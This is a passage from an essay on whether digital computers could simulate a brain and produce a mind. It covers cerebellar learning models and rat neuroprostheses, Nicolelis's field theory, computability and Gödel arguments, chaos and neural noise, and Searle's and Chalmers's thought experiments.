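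The group also used the simulation to make a comparison that would be very difficult in an animal, running versions in which learning changed different synapses. When learning changed only the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells, the Purkinje cells led, as in the rabbits. When it changed only the synapses from granule cells to interneurons, the interneurons led slightly. When it changed both, too many interneurons led. These results favour the first version, but the researchers could compare only the sites they had thought to include.

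The model could learn at intervals of 150 and 200 ms, and at intervals above 700 ms, only with the feedback. With the feedback, it also learned better at most intermediate intervals, and fewer synapses weakened. This would be a good reason for a brain to have the connection, but Halverson and colleagues did not test this effect in animals. That would require switching off that one connection while leaving the rest of the circuit intact.

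### Is the learning rule right?

Neuroscientists still disagree about where this learning takes place. *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* (2024) reviews evidence that one of the deep nuclei, the anterior interpositus, is important for eyelid conditioning. It also describes how Welsh and Harvey damaged this nucleus in rabbits. The animals' learned blinks changed in timing and size but did not disappear, and their reflex blinks were also impaired. On this evidence, the nucleus might help produce the learned blink without storing the memory of it.

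*Role of the motor cortex in the generation of classically conditioned eyelid* (2021) reports that one type of neuron in the same nucleus does not seem to start the learned response in mice. It also discusses the idea that learning is spread over several regions, some of them outside the cerebellum. Parras, Leal-Campanario and colleagues (2022) point out in *Functional properties of eyelid conditioned responses and involved brain centers* that not all researchers accept that the cerebellum acquires and stores these responses.

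Lurcher mice, which carry a mutation that destroys their Purkinje cells, are harder for the standard theory to explain. If learning depends on synapses onto Purkinje cells, these mice should learn badly or not at all. Yet *Lurcher Mouse as a Model of Cerebellar Syndromes* (2025) describes an experiment in which they acquired the eyelid response on a similar learning curve to normal mice, though their responses were much smaller. The review interprets this to mean that the cerebellar cortex affects the quality and size of the response but is not needed to acquire it.

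This doesn't refute Mauk's model, because Lurcher mice lose their Purkinje cells early in life and their brains have time to adapt. The review suggests that the interpositus and the red nucleus, another movement centre, compensate for the loss. But both of the model's learning rules involve Purkinje cells, so deleting those cells from the simulation would probably stop it from learning. To explain how the mice learn, a model would need some other place for learning to happen.

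The role of the climbing fibres is also in dispute. *The Roles of the Olivocerebellar Pathway in Motor Learning and Motor Control* (Lang, Apps and colleagues, 2016) examines the long-standing proposal that the fibres help control movements in progress as well as causing synapses to change. Some theorists go further and suggest that learning sets only the timing of the cerebellum's output. A model can match many recordings and still be based on the wrong theory of learning, particularly if rival theories predict similar activity in the cells that researchers record.

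### A cerebellum with as many neurons as a human's

Mauk's 2022 model has about 13,000 neurons. Yamaura and colleagues built one with 68 billion, about as many as a human cerebellum has, and ran it on Japan's K computer. They divided the cerebellum into tiles of one square millimetre, each with about 828,000 neurons, and assigned one tile to each of the machine's 82,944 processors. Most connections in the cerebellum are short, so each tile needed to exchange spikes only with its neighbours. A brain region with many long connections would be much harder to divide this way.

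The model had 5.4 trillion synapses and took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that speed, simulating an hour would take 24 days. Yamaura and colleagues hoped to run the model in real time on Fugaku, K's successor, which they expected to have 100 times K's computing capability. That alone would still leave the simulation almost six times slower than real time, so they would also have needed more efficient software.

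To test the model, the researchers simulated the optokinetic response, the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a slowly moving scene. They fed in a signal that rose and fell like the movement of the scene. The Purkinje cells' firing rose and fell between about 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range of recordings from rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. The cells that would command the eye muscles also followed a suitable pattern. The model reproduced the neural activity behind the reflex but not the eye movement, because it had no simulated eyes. The description of this test mentions only 1,024 input cells, the number that would fit on one tile, so the test may have used a much smaller network than the 68-billion-neuron run.

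The software had no rule for changing synapses, so the model could not learn as animals do, whose optokinetic response improves over hours or days of training. Some of the model's activity at rest was also unrealistic. Its Golgi cells fired about once every ten seconds, whereas those recorded in rodents fire 2 to 25 times a second. This matters because Golgi cells are supposed to help create the granule cells' changing patterns of activity.

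The K computer run showed that a supercomputer retired in 2019 could hold and update a network with as many neurons as a human cerebellum. Mauk's model is five million times smaller, but it is more informative about what the cerebellum does, because it learns a task and researchers have compared its inner workings with an animal's.

### Replacing the circuit in a living rat

A more direct test is to connect an artificial circuit to an animal and see whether it can do the job of the real one. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, tried this with one rat. They anaesthetised the rat, which prevents it from learning or producing conditioned blinks, and let a computer model take over from its undamaged cerebellum.

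One set of electrodes picked up the response to the sound in the pontine nuclei, the source of the mossy fibres. Another electrode picked up the response to the air puff in the inferior olive. When the model produced a blink signal, a third electrode stimulated the nucleus that controls the facial muscles.

The model was extremely simple. When it detects the sound, it starts a signal that falls from 1 to 0.5 over 350 ms. It multiplies this signal by a single adjustable number, the weight w, and triggers a blink if the result drops below 0.2. If the signal falls at a steady rate, the delay between detecting the sound and triggering the blink is

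delay = 700 × (1 − 0.2/w) ms

At the starting weight, w = 0.5, the result never drops below 0.25, so there is no blink. Each time the model detects a puff at a suitable time after the sound, it lowers w. Blinks begin once w falls below 0.4, and when w reaches 0.25, they come 140 ms after the model detects the sound. If no puff follows the sound, w goes up again.

Herreros and colleagues gave the rat 190 trials with the sound and the puff 300 ms apart, followed by 180 with the sound alone. The rat first blinked on trial 29 and made its first well-timed blink on trial 118. By the end of the paired trials, it was regularly making well-timed blinks, on average about 50 ms before the puff. Once the puffs stopped, it made only four more well-timed blinks and did not blink at all in the last 60 trials.

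The recording from the inferior olive had two serious problems. The electrode detected only 38% of the puffs, and the background activity drifted upwards during training and down again afterwards. That drift alone could have pushed the weight in the right direction. To check, the researchers ran 20,000 simulations in which the detected puffs had no particular timing relative to the sound. These usually produced some blinks, but fewer than the real experiment, so the drift probably explains only part of the result. The pulses that caused each blink also masked the olive's signal for two seconds.

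In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis for the substitution of a cerebellar learning*, Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015) put a similar model on a chip with one artificial synapse and connected it to three anaesthetised rats. In the last third of training, the rats blinked on 45%, 23% and 50% of trials. The puff came 300 ms after the tone, but the blinks began at 313, 342 and 169 ms on average, so in two of the three rats they usually started too late to protect the eye. In a living cerebellum, the deep nuclei inhibit the inferior olive after a short delay, which stops the error signal once the blink comes early enough. The chip had no such delay, and Hogri and colleagues expected the blinks to start at about the same time as the puff.

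These devices used signals from real brains to reproduce acquisition and extinction in living animals. This supports the theory that weakening one type of synapse can be enough for this kind of learning, but it provides much less support for detailed brain simulation. A single changing number replaced thousands of synapses, so the behaviour was too simple to show whether the devices had copied the circuit. Replacing parts of a brain to test whether a machine can have a mind would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

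### Mauk's ten-year forecast

In May 2018, Airhart reported that Mauk believed there could be a digital cerebellum within about a decade that was compact and accurate enough to help people with paralysis walk in powered exoskeletons. At the time, simulating even a stripped-down cerebellum took far more computing power than a standard desktop computer had.

The computing may be easier than making the model accurate. Yamaura and colleagues mention an earlier model with 100,000 neurons that ran in real time on a graphics processor, and others that controlled robots. But Mauk's 2022 model simulates only one strip of the cerebellum and one movement, while walking requires many muscles to coordinate and continually adjust to the ground. An implant would also have to read signals from the nervous system reliably for years, and this was difficult in the rat experiments even for an hour or two. Judging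 by this work, 2028 looks optimistic, although a device that only helped to smooth an exoskeleton's movements could work with much less than a complete digital cerebellum.

### How far does this success carry over?

Hogri and colleagues explain that they could build their device because scientists had mapped the cerebellum's small-scale wiring well, the signals for the tone, the puff and the blink travel along separate pathways, and the learned response is a single movement with a well-known learning curve. Few other brain regions meet all these conditions. In most of the cerebral cortex, the wiring is less regular, and no known fibre delivers an error signal as easy to identify as a climbing fibre's.

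Eyelid conditioning is only a small part of what the cerebellum does. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes evidence that it does much more than refine movements. Its circuit looks similar throughout, so researchers often assume that it performs the same kind of calculation everywhere. If they are right, a good model of the eyelid strip could be reused widely with different inputs and outputs. But modellers would still need to find out what those inputs and outputs mean, which is much harder for a region involved in language than for one that closes an eye.

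The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, so Yamaura and colleagues suggest that simulating a human-scale cerebellum would complete 80% of a human-scale brain simulation. That figure counts neurons and is a poor measure of progress towards a thinking machine. The few people born without a cerebellum tend to learn to walk and speak late, and many have lasting difficulties with movement, speech and sometimes reasoning, but they can still think and hold conversations. Most of what a simulation would need to think must therefore be in the other 20%.

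## Can a digital computer reproduce what a brain does?

Miguel Nicolelis, an emeritus professor at Duke University, thinks that no digital computer will ever do what a brain does. In September 2026, he told an audience in São Paulo that the brain is not a computer, never was and never will be, according to Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026). He holds this view after decades of connecting brains to computers. His group recorded from many neurons at once in rats, monkeys and people, and used the recordings to control robotic limbs. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup, a paraplegic man kicked a ball while wearing an exoskeleton that responded to his brain activity.

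He and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel made the full case in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). Cicurel had been on the other side of the question: Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book, describe him as a founder of the Blue Brain project, which set out to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering. The blog post Social Democracy 21st Century's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016) summarises their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

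1. The brain is partly digital and partly analogue. Spikes are all-or-nothing, like digital signals, but large groups of neurons also produce electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously.
2. These fields act back on the neurons, so the brain works as a single system in which nobody can separate software from hardware.
3. Some of the information in this system carries meaning. Cicurel and Nicolelis call it Gödelian information. They contrast it with Shannon information, the kind that engineers measure in bits, which has no meaning of its own.
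4. A Turing machine can handle only Shannon information, so it cannot reproduce the brain.

They conclude that the brain is closer to a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that can compute things no Turing machine can.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about Gödelian information. To prove that something is non-computable, a mathematician specifies a problem exactly and then shows that no program can solve it. Saying that a signal has meaning does not specify such a problem. When someone hears the word "fire" and runs, the word's meaning affects what the neurons do, and the question is whether a program could calculate that effect. If it could, the simulated person would run too. Whether the simulated person would understand the word is a question about minds, since a machine could compute everything correctly and still not understand it.

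### Evolution and plasticity

Nicolelis also argues from the brain's history. In 2015 he told the journalist Kathleen Miles that evolution was a huge sequence of random events, and that people would not appear if it ran again. He said that the brain had no blueprint and that people cannot reverse engineer something they did not build. He was still making the argument after ChatGPT appeared. Teixeira (2023), in *IA não é inteligência e sim marketing para explorar trabalho humano*, reports his view that binary code cannot compute the results of millions of years of evolution.

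He is probably right that evolution would not repeat itself, but copying something doesn't require repeating its history. In 2002, Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer made infectious poliovirus in a laboratory from its published genetic sequence, without repeating the evolution that produced it. Their work shows that an evolved origin is not in itself an obstacle to copying something. But a brain is enormously more complicated than a virus, so we can infer little from this about how hard a brain would be to copy.

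His argument from plasticity is more specific to computers. In *Miguel Nicolelis*, an interview from The Mind of the Universe, he says that a machine that needs code cannot reproduce the brain because the brain continually adapts. But a program can change as it runs. *Turing is among us* explains that computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, so a program can treat its own instructions as data. Brain simulations rarely need to change their own instructions. In Mauk's model of the cerebellum, the synapse strengths change while the learning rule stays fixed. A program could also add and delete synapses if modellers knew the rules that real synapses follow.

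### Can digital machines handle analogue signals?

Nicolelis accepts that digital processes can approximate analogue ones but denies that they can emulate them. The distinction matters only if what the approximation misses makes a difference.

A compact disc stores sound as 44,100 numbers a second for each channel, and each number can take 65,536 values. The original sound wave was continuous, yet sampling at this rate can capture every frequency up to about 22,000 cycles a second, which is beyond the range of human hearing. Rounding leaves a small error, which engineers can shrink by using more digits. A brain simulation similarly calculates a voltage at each time step, and the modeller can shorten the steps or add digits until doing so no longer changes the results that matter.

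There is no obvious reason a computer couldn't simulate the brain's electromagnetic fields too. Physicists have had equations for such fields since the nineteenth century, and engineers use computers to solve them when designing antennas. Wittum's early simulations did something similar for a single neuron. Adding fields to a model of a whole brain would be a practical problem, because it would take much more computation.

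There is reasonable evidence that electric fields affect neurons. Scientific American describes an experiment on slices of brain tissue in which neurons influenced each other across a cut through the electric field alone. The effect mostly disappeared when the gap reached 400 microns (0.4 mm). The magazine also reports that some retinal neurons work without firing spikes. A model that includes only spikes and synapses might therefore leave out something important. However, an effect that fades within half a millimetre is much more modest than a field that integrates the whole brain.

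The magnetic side of the theory looks weaker. In his 2020 book *The True Creator of Everything*, Nicolelis subtitled his chapter on the theory "It All Comes Down to One Picotesla of Magnetic Power". A picotesla is a trillionth of a tesla, and many hospital MRI scanners have a field of three teslas, three trillion times as strong. People lying in them can still do arithmetic and recall memories. The objection isn't decisive, because a steady field does not drive currents through stationary tissue as a changing one does. But anyone who thinks such weak fields are important to brain function needs to explain why a scanner doesn't disrupt it.

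Even a successful field theory would not rule out thinking machines. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) also treats the brain as a hybrid of digital and field computing. He sees this as a route to artificial general intelligence, presumably because engineers could build machines that compute with fields too.

### Has anyone tested the theory?

Cicurel and Nicolelis offered 23 predictions by which others could falsify their theory, according to Danaylov. Social Democracy 21st Century describes two of them.

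One prediction is that the brain's white matter, the bundles of long axons that connect its regions, acts as a set of "biological coils" that stop working in deep sleep, in a coma and under anaesthesia. Indirect evidence comes from Marcello Massimini and colleagues (2005), who used a magnetic pulse to activate a small patch of cortex. In people who were awake, the activity spread to distant regions, whereas in deep sleep it faded quickly and stayed near the patch. This fits the prediction if "stop working" means that distant regions communicate less, but not if it means that the axons fall silent, because slow waves of activity travel across the cortex during deep sleep. Several other theories of consciousness also predict that communication breaks down, so the result doesn't favour this one.

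The other prediction is that more complex brains need more white matter. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 2000 that, across 59 species of mammal, the volume of white matter grows faster than that of grey matter, where the cell bodies are. Their formula implies that a brain with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. Since this was known 15 years before the book, it hardly counts as a successful prediction. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that larger brains need more and longer wiring.

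No published experiment appears to have tested the theory against a rival that makes different predictions. Pacífico and Dantas wrote in 2023 that the theory still needed extensive experimental investigation. Even if both predictions were confirmed, they would support a role for white matter but not the central claim, because a computer might still be able to simulate the coils.

### Non-computable, unpredictable or too expensive?

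Arguments against brain simulation often slide between three different problems.

| Problem | What it means | Example | Would a faster computer help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-computable | No program gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory | The halting problem | No |
| Unpredictable | Small unknown differences at the start, or chance events, change the outcome | The weather two months from now | Very little |
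| Too expensive | A method exists, but it needs more time or memory than anyone has | Perfect play in chess | Yes, if it were fast enough |

In his interview with Miles, Nicolelis said that some natural phenomena are not computable and compared them to the weather and the stock market. Those are examples of unpredictability, which does not rule out computability. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded one value from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. A simple program had produced both runs, so the simulated weather was computable, even though it was practically impossible to forecast from rounded numbers.

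Nicolelis also described non-computable functions as ones that "cannot be solved analytically", meaning that no neat formula gives the answer. But many computable problems also lack such a formula. No general formula describes how three bodies move under each other's gravity, yet computers routinely calculate such orbits. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid's nerve fibre can't be solved with a formula either, but Huxley worked out the solutions step by step on a hand-cranked calculator.

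Randomness doesn't give a brain any useful advantage over a computer. No program can generate the exact results of a truly random series of coin tosses, so in a strict sense the series is non-computable. But a computer can use a source of random bits, either built in or attached. In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that adding fair coin tosses to a Turing machine does not let it compute any function it could not already compute. A simulation of a noisy synapse has to get the probabilities right, but it doesn't have to reproduce the same sequence of random events.

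The Church-Turing thesis, named after Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Nicolelis is right that this is not a claim about nature, a point his opponents often get wrong. The stronger claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any precision, is a conjecture about physics. *Turing is among us* supports something close to it by observing that nobody has invented a mechanical computing process that a Turing machine could not approximate to any precision. This is good evidence about machines, but nobody invented the brain, so someone who suspects that it is different can reasonably ask for evidence from neurons.

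In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation can turn a computable starting shape into a non-computable one, which hints at what non-computable physics might look like. This happens only if the starting wave is irregular in a way physicists don't expect to find in nature, and nothing suggests that neurons depend on such waves.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

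The best-known attempt to prove that minds can do more than computers uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems, sets of axioms and rules that a computer could use to prove statements. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

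The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates people from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose that a program could reproduce everything a human mathematician can prove. The mathematician's provable statements would then be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician reasons consistently, so F is consistent.
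3. A consistent F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the starting assumption. No such program exists.

Gödel's theorem guarantees that F cannot prove G. But Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, which means knowing that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

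No one knows whether people are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, but in 1902, as the second volume of that work was going to press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that its axioms contradicted each other. If F described a human brain, it would be a set of rules too large for anyone to survey, so a mathematician couldn't check its consistency by inspecting it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that Lucas's argument is compatible with people being machines, provided they can't find out which machines they are.

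Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so his argument should apply to the conclusions they would regard as beyond doubt after careful checking. Frege would presumably have regarded his axioms that way in 1901, but they were inconsistent. Careful checking makes errors rarer, but the argument requires a guarantee that none remain.

The argument also applies poorly to brain simulation. A program that simulates a mathematician's brain calculates voltages, and it can do so without error even when the simulated mathematician says that 7 × 8 = 54. The mathematician's statements are not theorems of the rules for voltages, just as a real mathematician's mistakes are not theorems of chemistry. Turing made a related point in 1947 when he said that nobody could expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

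Nicolelis told Miles that Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition as well as numbers. Gödel did believe something like this, but in a 1951 lecture he claimed to have established only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve.

Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can calculate what a quantum system will do, although perhaps extremely slowly. He therefore proposed a physical process that no one has discovered, and later suggested with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that it takes place in tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Evidence that neurons use quantum effects would support his conclusion only if no computer could simulate those effects, and there is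 little reason to expect that without the argument from Gödel.

### What chaos does to a simulation

A more practical worry is that tiny errors in a simulation might grow until it no longer resembles the brain. If an error in a model's voltages doubles every 10 ms, then after 100 ms it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large.

In the worked example near the start, a neuron's voltage had to rise 20 mV from rest to reach its threshold. A measurement error of 0.001 mV would grow to about 1 mV in 100 ms and to 20 mV after about 143 ms, by which time the model could no longer predict which neurons were about to fire. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 100 ms. Over a full second, the error would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰, and no instrument could measure precisely enough to compensate.

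The doubling time is invented, but real cortex does seem to amplify small disturbances. Michael London and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron caused about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connected to. We will probably never be able to forecast a brain's spikes exactly, even a second ahead.

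A simulation can copy a brain without predicting exactly what that brain will do. Because the model's neurons obey the same limits as real ones, the error grows only until the simulation and the brain differ about as much as the same brain would on two occasions. A simulated person might hesitate before answering a question that the original would have answered at once, but the original sometimes hesitates too. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows for such differences, since it requires an emulation to stay within the range of what the brain might have done. Nicolelis drew nearly the same distinction when he told Miles that one can know the average of what people search for online but cannot predict the stream of searches second by second. An emulation would need to reproduce one person's averages and patterns, but would not need to predict that person's behavior from moment to moment.

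Because the brain learns, the copy and the original would also diverge permanently. After a year, they would have different memories, as identical twins do after a year in different cities.

Even if a brain circuit is chaotic, researchers could test a model of it fairly by running the model many times with slightly different starting points, recording from an animal over many trials, and comparing the spread of the results. If the animal blinks between 400 and 480 ms after a tone on nearly every trial, but the model's blinks range from 200 to 700 ms, the model is wrong, no matter how chaotic the circuit is.

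### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think that the problem goes deeper than chaos. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body together.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to reproduce what it does.
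3. Engineers can run something on a computer only if they have an adequate mathematical model of it.
4. A computer with general intelligence is therefore impossible.

They call a system complex when its parts change, new kinds of part appear, energy constantly flows through it, its behaviour depends on context, and its future need not resemble its past. A casino can rely on its dice because next year's throws will follow the same odds as last year's. But in a conversation, one remark can change what both speakers want from it, so a model fitted to old conversations may be wrong about this one.

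This is a good argument against writing down equations for a whole person. Brain simulation is meant to avoid that task by modelling the parts instead. Even if a person's behaviour never repeats, their ion channels open and close by the same physics every time. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the parts change too, since cells switch genes on and off and grow new connections. A model would then need rules for those changes, and perhaps for whatever controls them. Whether this chain of rules ends at a manageable level of detail is an empirical question. If it ended only at individual atoms, a simulation would take far too much computing power, but it would still be computable.

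The requirement for an adequate model of human intelligence looks doubtful for another reason. In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a program at the same time, then choose which was human. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people chose it 73% of the time. Five-minute chats test far less than dialogue in its full generality. Still, GPT-4.5's engineers had no equations for conversation when they started. They trained a network on text, and it learned far more of the skill than Landgrebe and Smith's argument would lead one to expect.

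### How noise limits the precision a simulation needs

Neurons are noisy. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and at many brain synapses an arriving spike releases neurotransmitter less than half the time. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification they observed would make a cortical neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 mV independently of any stimulus.

A simulation gains nothing by being much more precise than the brain's own noise. If a neuron's useful range is 20 mV and noise blurs each reading by 2 mV, other cells can distinguish only about ten levels, or a little over three bits of information. The voltage is still continuous, but differences much smaller than the noise carry no information that the rest of the brain could use. Standard computer arithmetic can store a voltage of −70 mV to within about 10⁻¹⁴ mV, which is over a hundred trillion times finer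 than that noise.

Noise also undermines the most rigorous case for a brain that computes more than a Turing machine. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann showed that an idealised analogue neural network could do this if its connection strengths were real numbers with infinitely many digits. Those digits in effect store the answers. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that common kinds of noise, even in tiny amounts, limit such a network to what a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can do, which is less than a Turing machine can. Their result covers networks of spiking neurons.

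Neurons can fire with precise timing, however. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into a neuron from a rat's cortex, and its spikes could recur at the same times to within less than a millisecond. A simulation with steps of 1 ms could not reproduce such timing, so modellers who think it matters need shorter steps. Also, the brain's noise masks only random errors in a model. If a model makes every excitatory synapse 10% too strong, the errors all push in the same direction, and the network may settle into something like an epileptic seizure.

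Several kinds of evidence would show that simulations need much more precision than this. Researchers might find that apparent noise in one neuron is a signal that other neurons use. The variation would then repeat when the animal's situation repeats, and removing it would change the animal's behaviour. Modellers might find that a simulated circuit's overall behaviour keeps changing however much they shorten the time steps and refine the measurements. The most useful experiment for Nicolelis's theory would cancel the brain's own fields in a living animal without touching its synapses. If the animal lost an ability, models of the brain would need to include the fields. To show that no digital computer could include them, someone would still have to find a field effect that the known equations cannot reproduce.

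## Would a simulated brain have a mind, and what test could show it?

Suppose engineers simulated a brain that behaved just as a living person's does. If it had a robot body, it would hold conversations, learn new games and perhaps object to being switched off. People would still disagree about whether it had a mind, partly because they mean different things by "mind".

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means. Consciousness, by contrast, is experience, such as the taste of coffee or the blueness of the sky, and general anaesthesia takes it away. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defines a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature.

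The simulated person would be intelligent by Seth's definition, because it could do whatever the original could do. But what something can do is a poor guide to whether it has experiences. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, and Seth knows of nobody who has called it conscious, although it works in much the same way as the language models that some people suspect are conscious. A newborn baby can do very little, yet most people are sure that it can feel pain.

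### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In *Minds Brains Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols and uses the rules to choose other symbols to pass back. These are excellent answers, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position as the man, and that running a program therefore can't be enough for understanding.

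Some of Searle's critics asked about a program that simulates every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for one synapse. The man turns the right valves and the answers come out, but Searle argued that neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, and that there is no more reason to expect simulated understanding to understand anything. In the interview *John Searle*, he says that more detail would make no difference. He compares the brain simulation to a simulation of someone digesting a pizza, which could include every subatomic particle and still digest nothing.

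Searle accepts that machines can think. He considers the brain a machine, and says an artificial one could think too if it had the same causal powers, even with a different chemistry. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he compared this to aeroplanes, which don't need feathers but do need to overcome gravity. He also wrote that we should in principle be able to build computers that exceed people at many activities. So Searle could agree with Mauk's title, and even with a forecast of machines that outperform everyone, while denying that running a program is enough to produce understanding.

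The most common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Daniel Dennett objected in The New York Review of Books that this misses the point, because nobody claims that the rest of the system gives the man new powers. Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) similarly point out in *Could a machine think?* that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain can.

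The man's job is also much harder to imagine than it seems in the story. If he simulated a human brain in steps of 1 ms and took one second to update each of its 86 billion neurons at each step, he would need about 2.7 million years to produce one second of brain activity. It is hard to know what to expect of such a system, so our intuitions about a man with a rule book are weak evidence.

The Churchlands illustrate the problem with a story about light. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have waved a magnet in a dark room, seen no light, and concluded that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low to be visible, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The story shows that a process can look obviously inadequate to people who don't yet know how the thing they are explaining works, though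 it doesn't show that Searle's room understands Chinese. The Churchlands would expect a faithful copy of a whole brain to think, given the right inputs, even if people played the parts of its neurons and synapses. That would take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population.

The comparison with rain also has a weakness. Rain has to be made of water, so a simulation of it isn't rain. *Dancing Pixies* (2009), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, argues that choosing rain as the example assumes that consciousness also depends on what a thing is made of, which is the point in dispute. Simulating some other processes does produce the real thing. If a computer simulates someone adding 17 and 25, it gets 42, which is just as valid an answer as a person's. A simulated chess player makes real moves and can beat a person. A later post on the blog (Conscious Entities, 2014)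 suggested a general rule that simulation doesn't produce physical things but does seem to work for abstract ones.

A simulation can produce what we usually want from thinking, which is a plan, a proof or a decision about which muscles to move. When artificial circuits took over from the cerebellum in anaesthetised rats, for instance, the rats' eyelids closed. As far as intelligence is concerned, then, thinking is like arithmetic, where a simulated calculation gives a real answer. Thinking is more like a storm if we care about the physical substances that brains make, since a simulated hypothalamus would produce none of the hormone oxytocin, just as a simulated storm would produce no rain.

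Searle could accept this and still deny that the simulation understands anything. He likewise says that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four. Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, asks what justifies treating a calculator differently from a person. His calculator calculates, and calculating is a kind of thinking, so it seems to follow that the calculator thinks. Most people reject that conclusion, but Hauser argues that the standards they use to exclude the calculator either exclude people too or are impossible to check.

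It is less clear whether consciousness is like the storm or the sum. In *The causal topography of cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) thinks it is like the storm, because feeling is a physical property like heat, and a simulated furnace can't heat a real house. In *Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), Chalmers thinks the mind is like the sum, because it depends only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. The two examples illustrate these views but give us no reason to prefer either.

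### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has an independent argument for his view. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses "qualia" to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine that surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Your behaviour stays the same.
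2. They continue until your whole brain is silicon. You speak and act as you always would have.
3. Suppose that the silicon brain has no experiences. Then your experience either vanished suddenly at some point or faded gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron took you from full experience to none, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, there was a stage at which you saw a dull pink where you used to see bright red. But you would still insist that the red was as vivid as ever, because the chips send your mouth the same signals. You would be alert and rational but completely wrong about your own experience.
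6. This is also hard to believe, so the silicon brain probably has the same experiences as the original.

In a second version, surgeons leave part of your visual system in place, install a silicon duplicate beside it, and add a switch that selects which one is connected to the rest of your brain. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue. But since both circuits send the same signals to the rest of your brain, you would never notice or mention any change.

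If the argument works, it supports a qualified form of substrate independence, on which two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. This doesn't guarantee that a silicon brain is possible. Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle would still hold if only neurons and their supporting cells could have the right organisation.

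People can be badly wrong about their own experience, which makes step 6 less secure. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. Chalmers can reply that these patients' reasoning is damaged too, whereas the person in his story reasons perfectly. A more stubborn sceptic would question whether the half-silicon person believes anything about the colour red. If chips don't produce experience, perhaps they don't produce sincere beliefs either, and the words "it's as vivid as ever" are only sounds. Nothing the half-silicon person says will persuade someone who thinks this.

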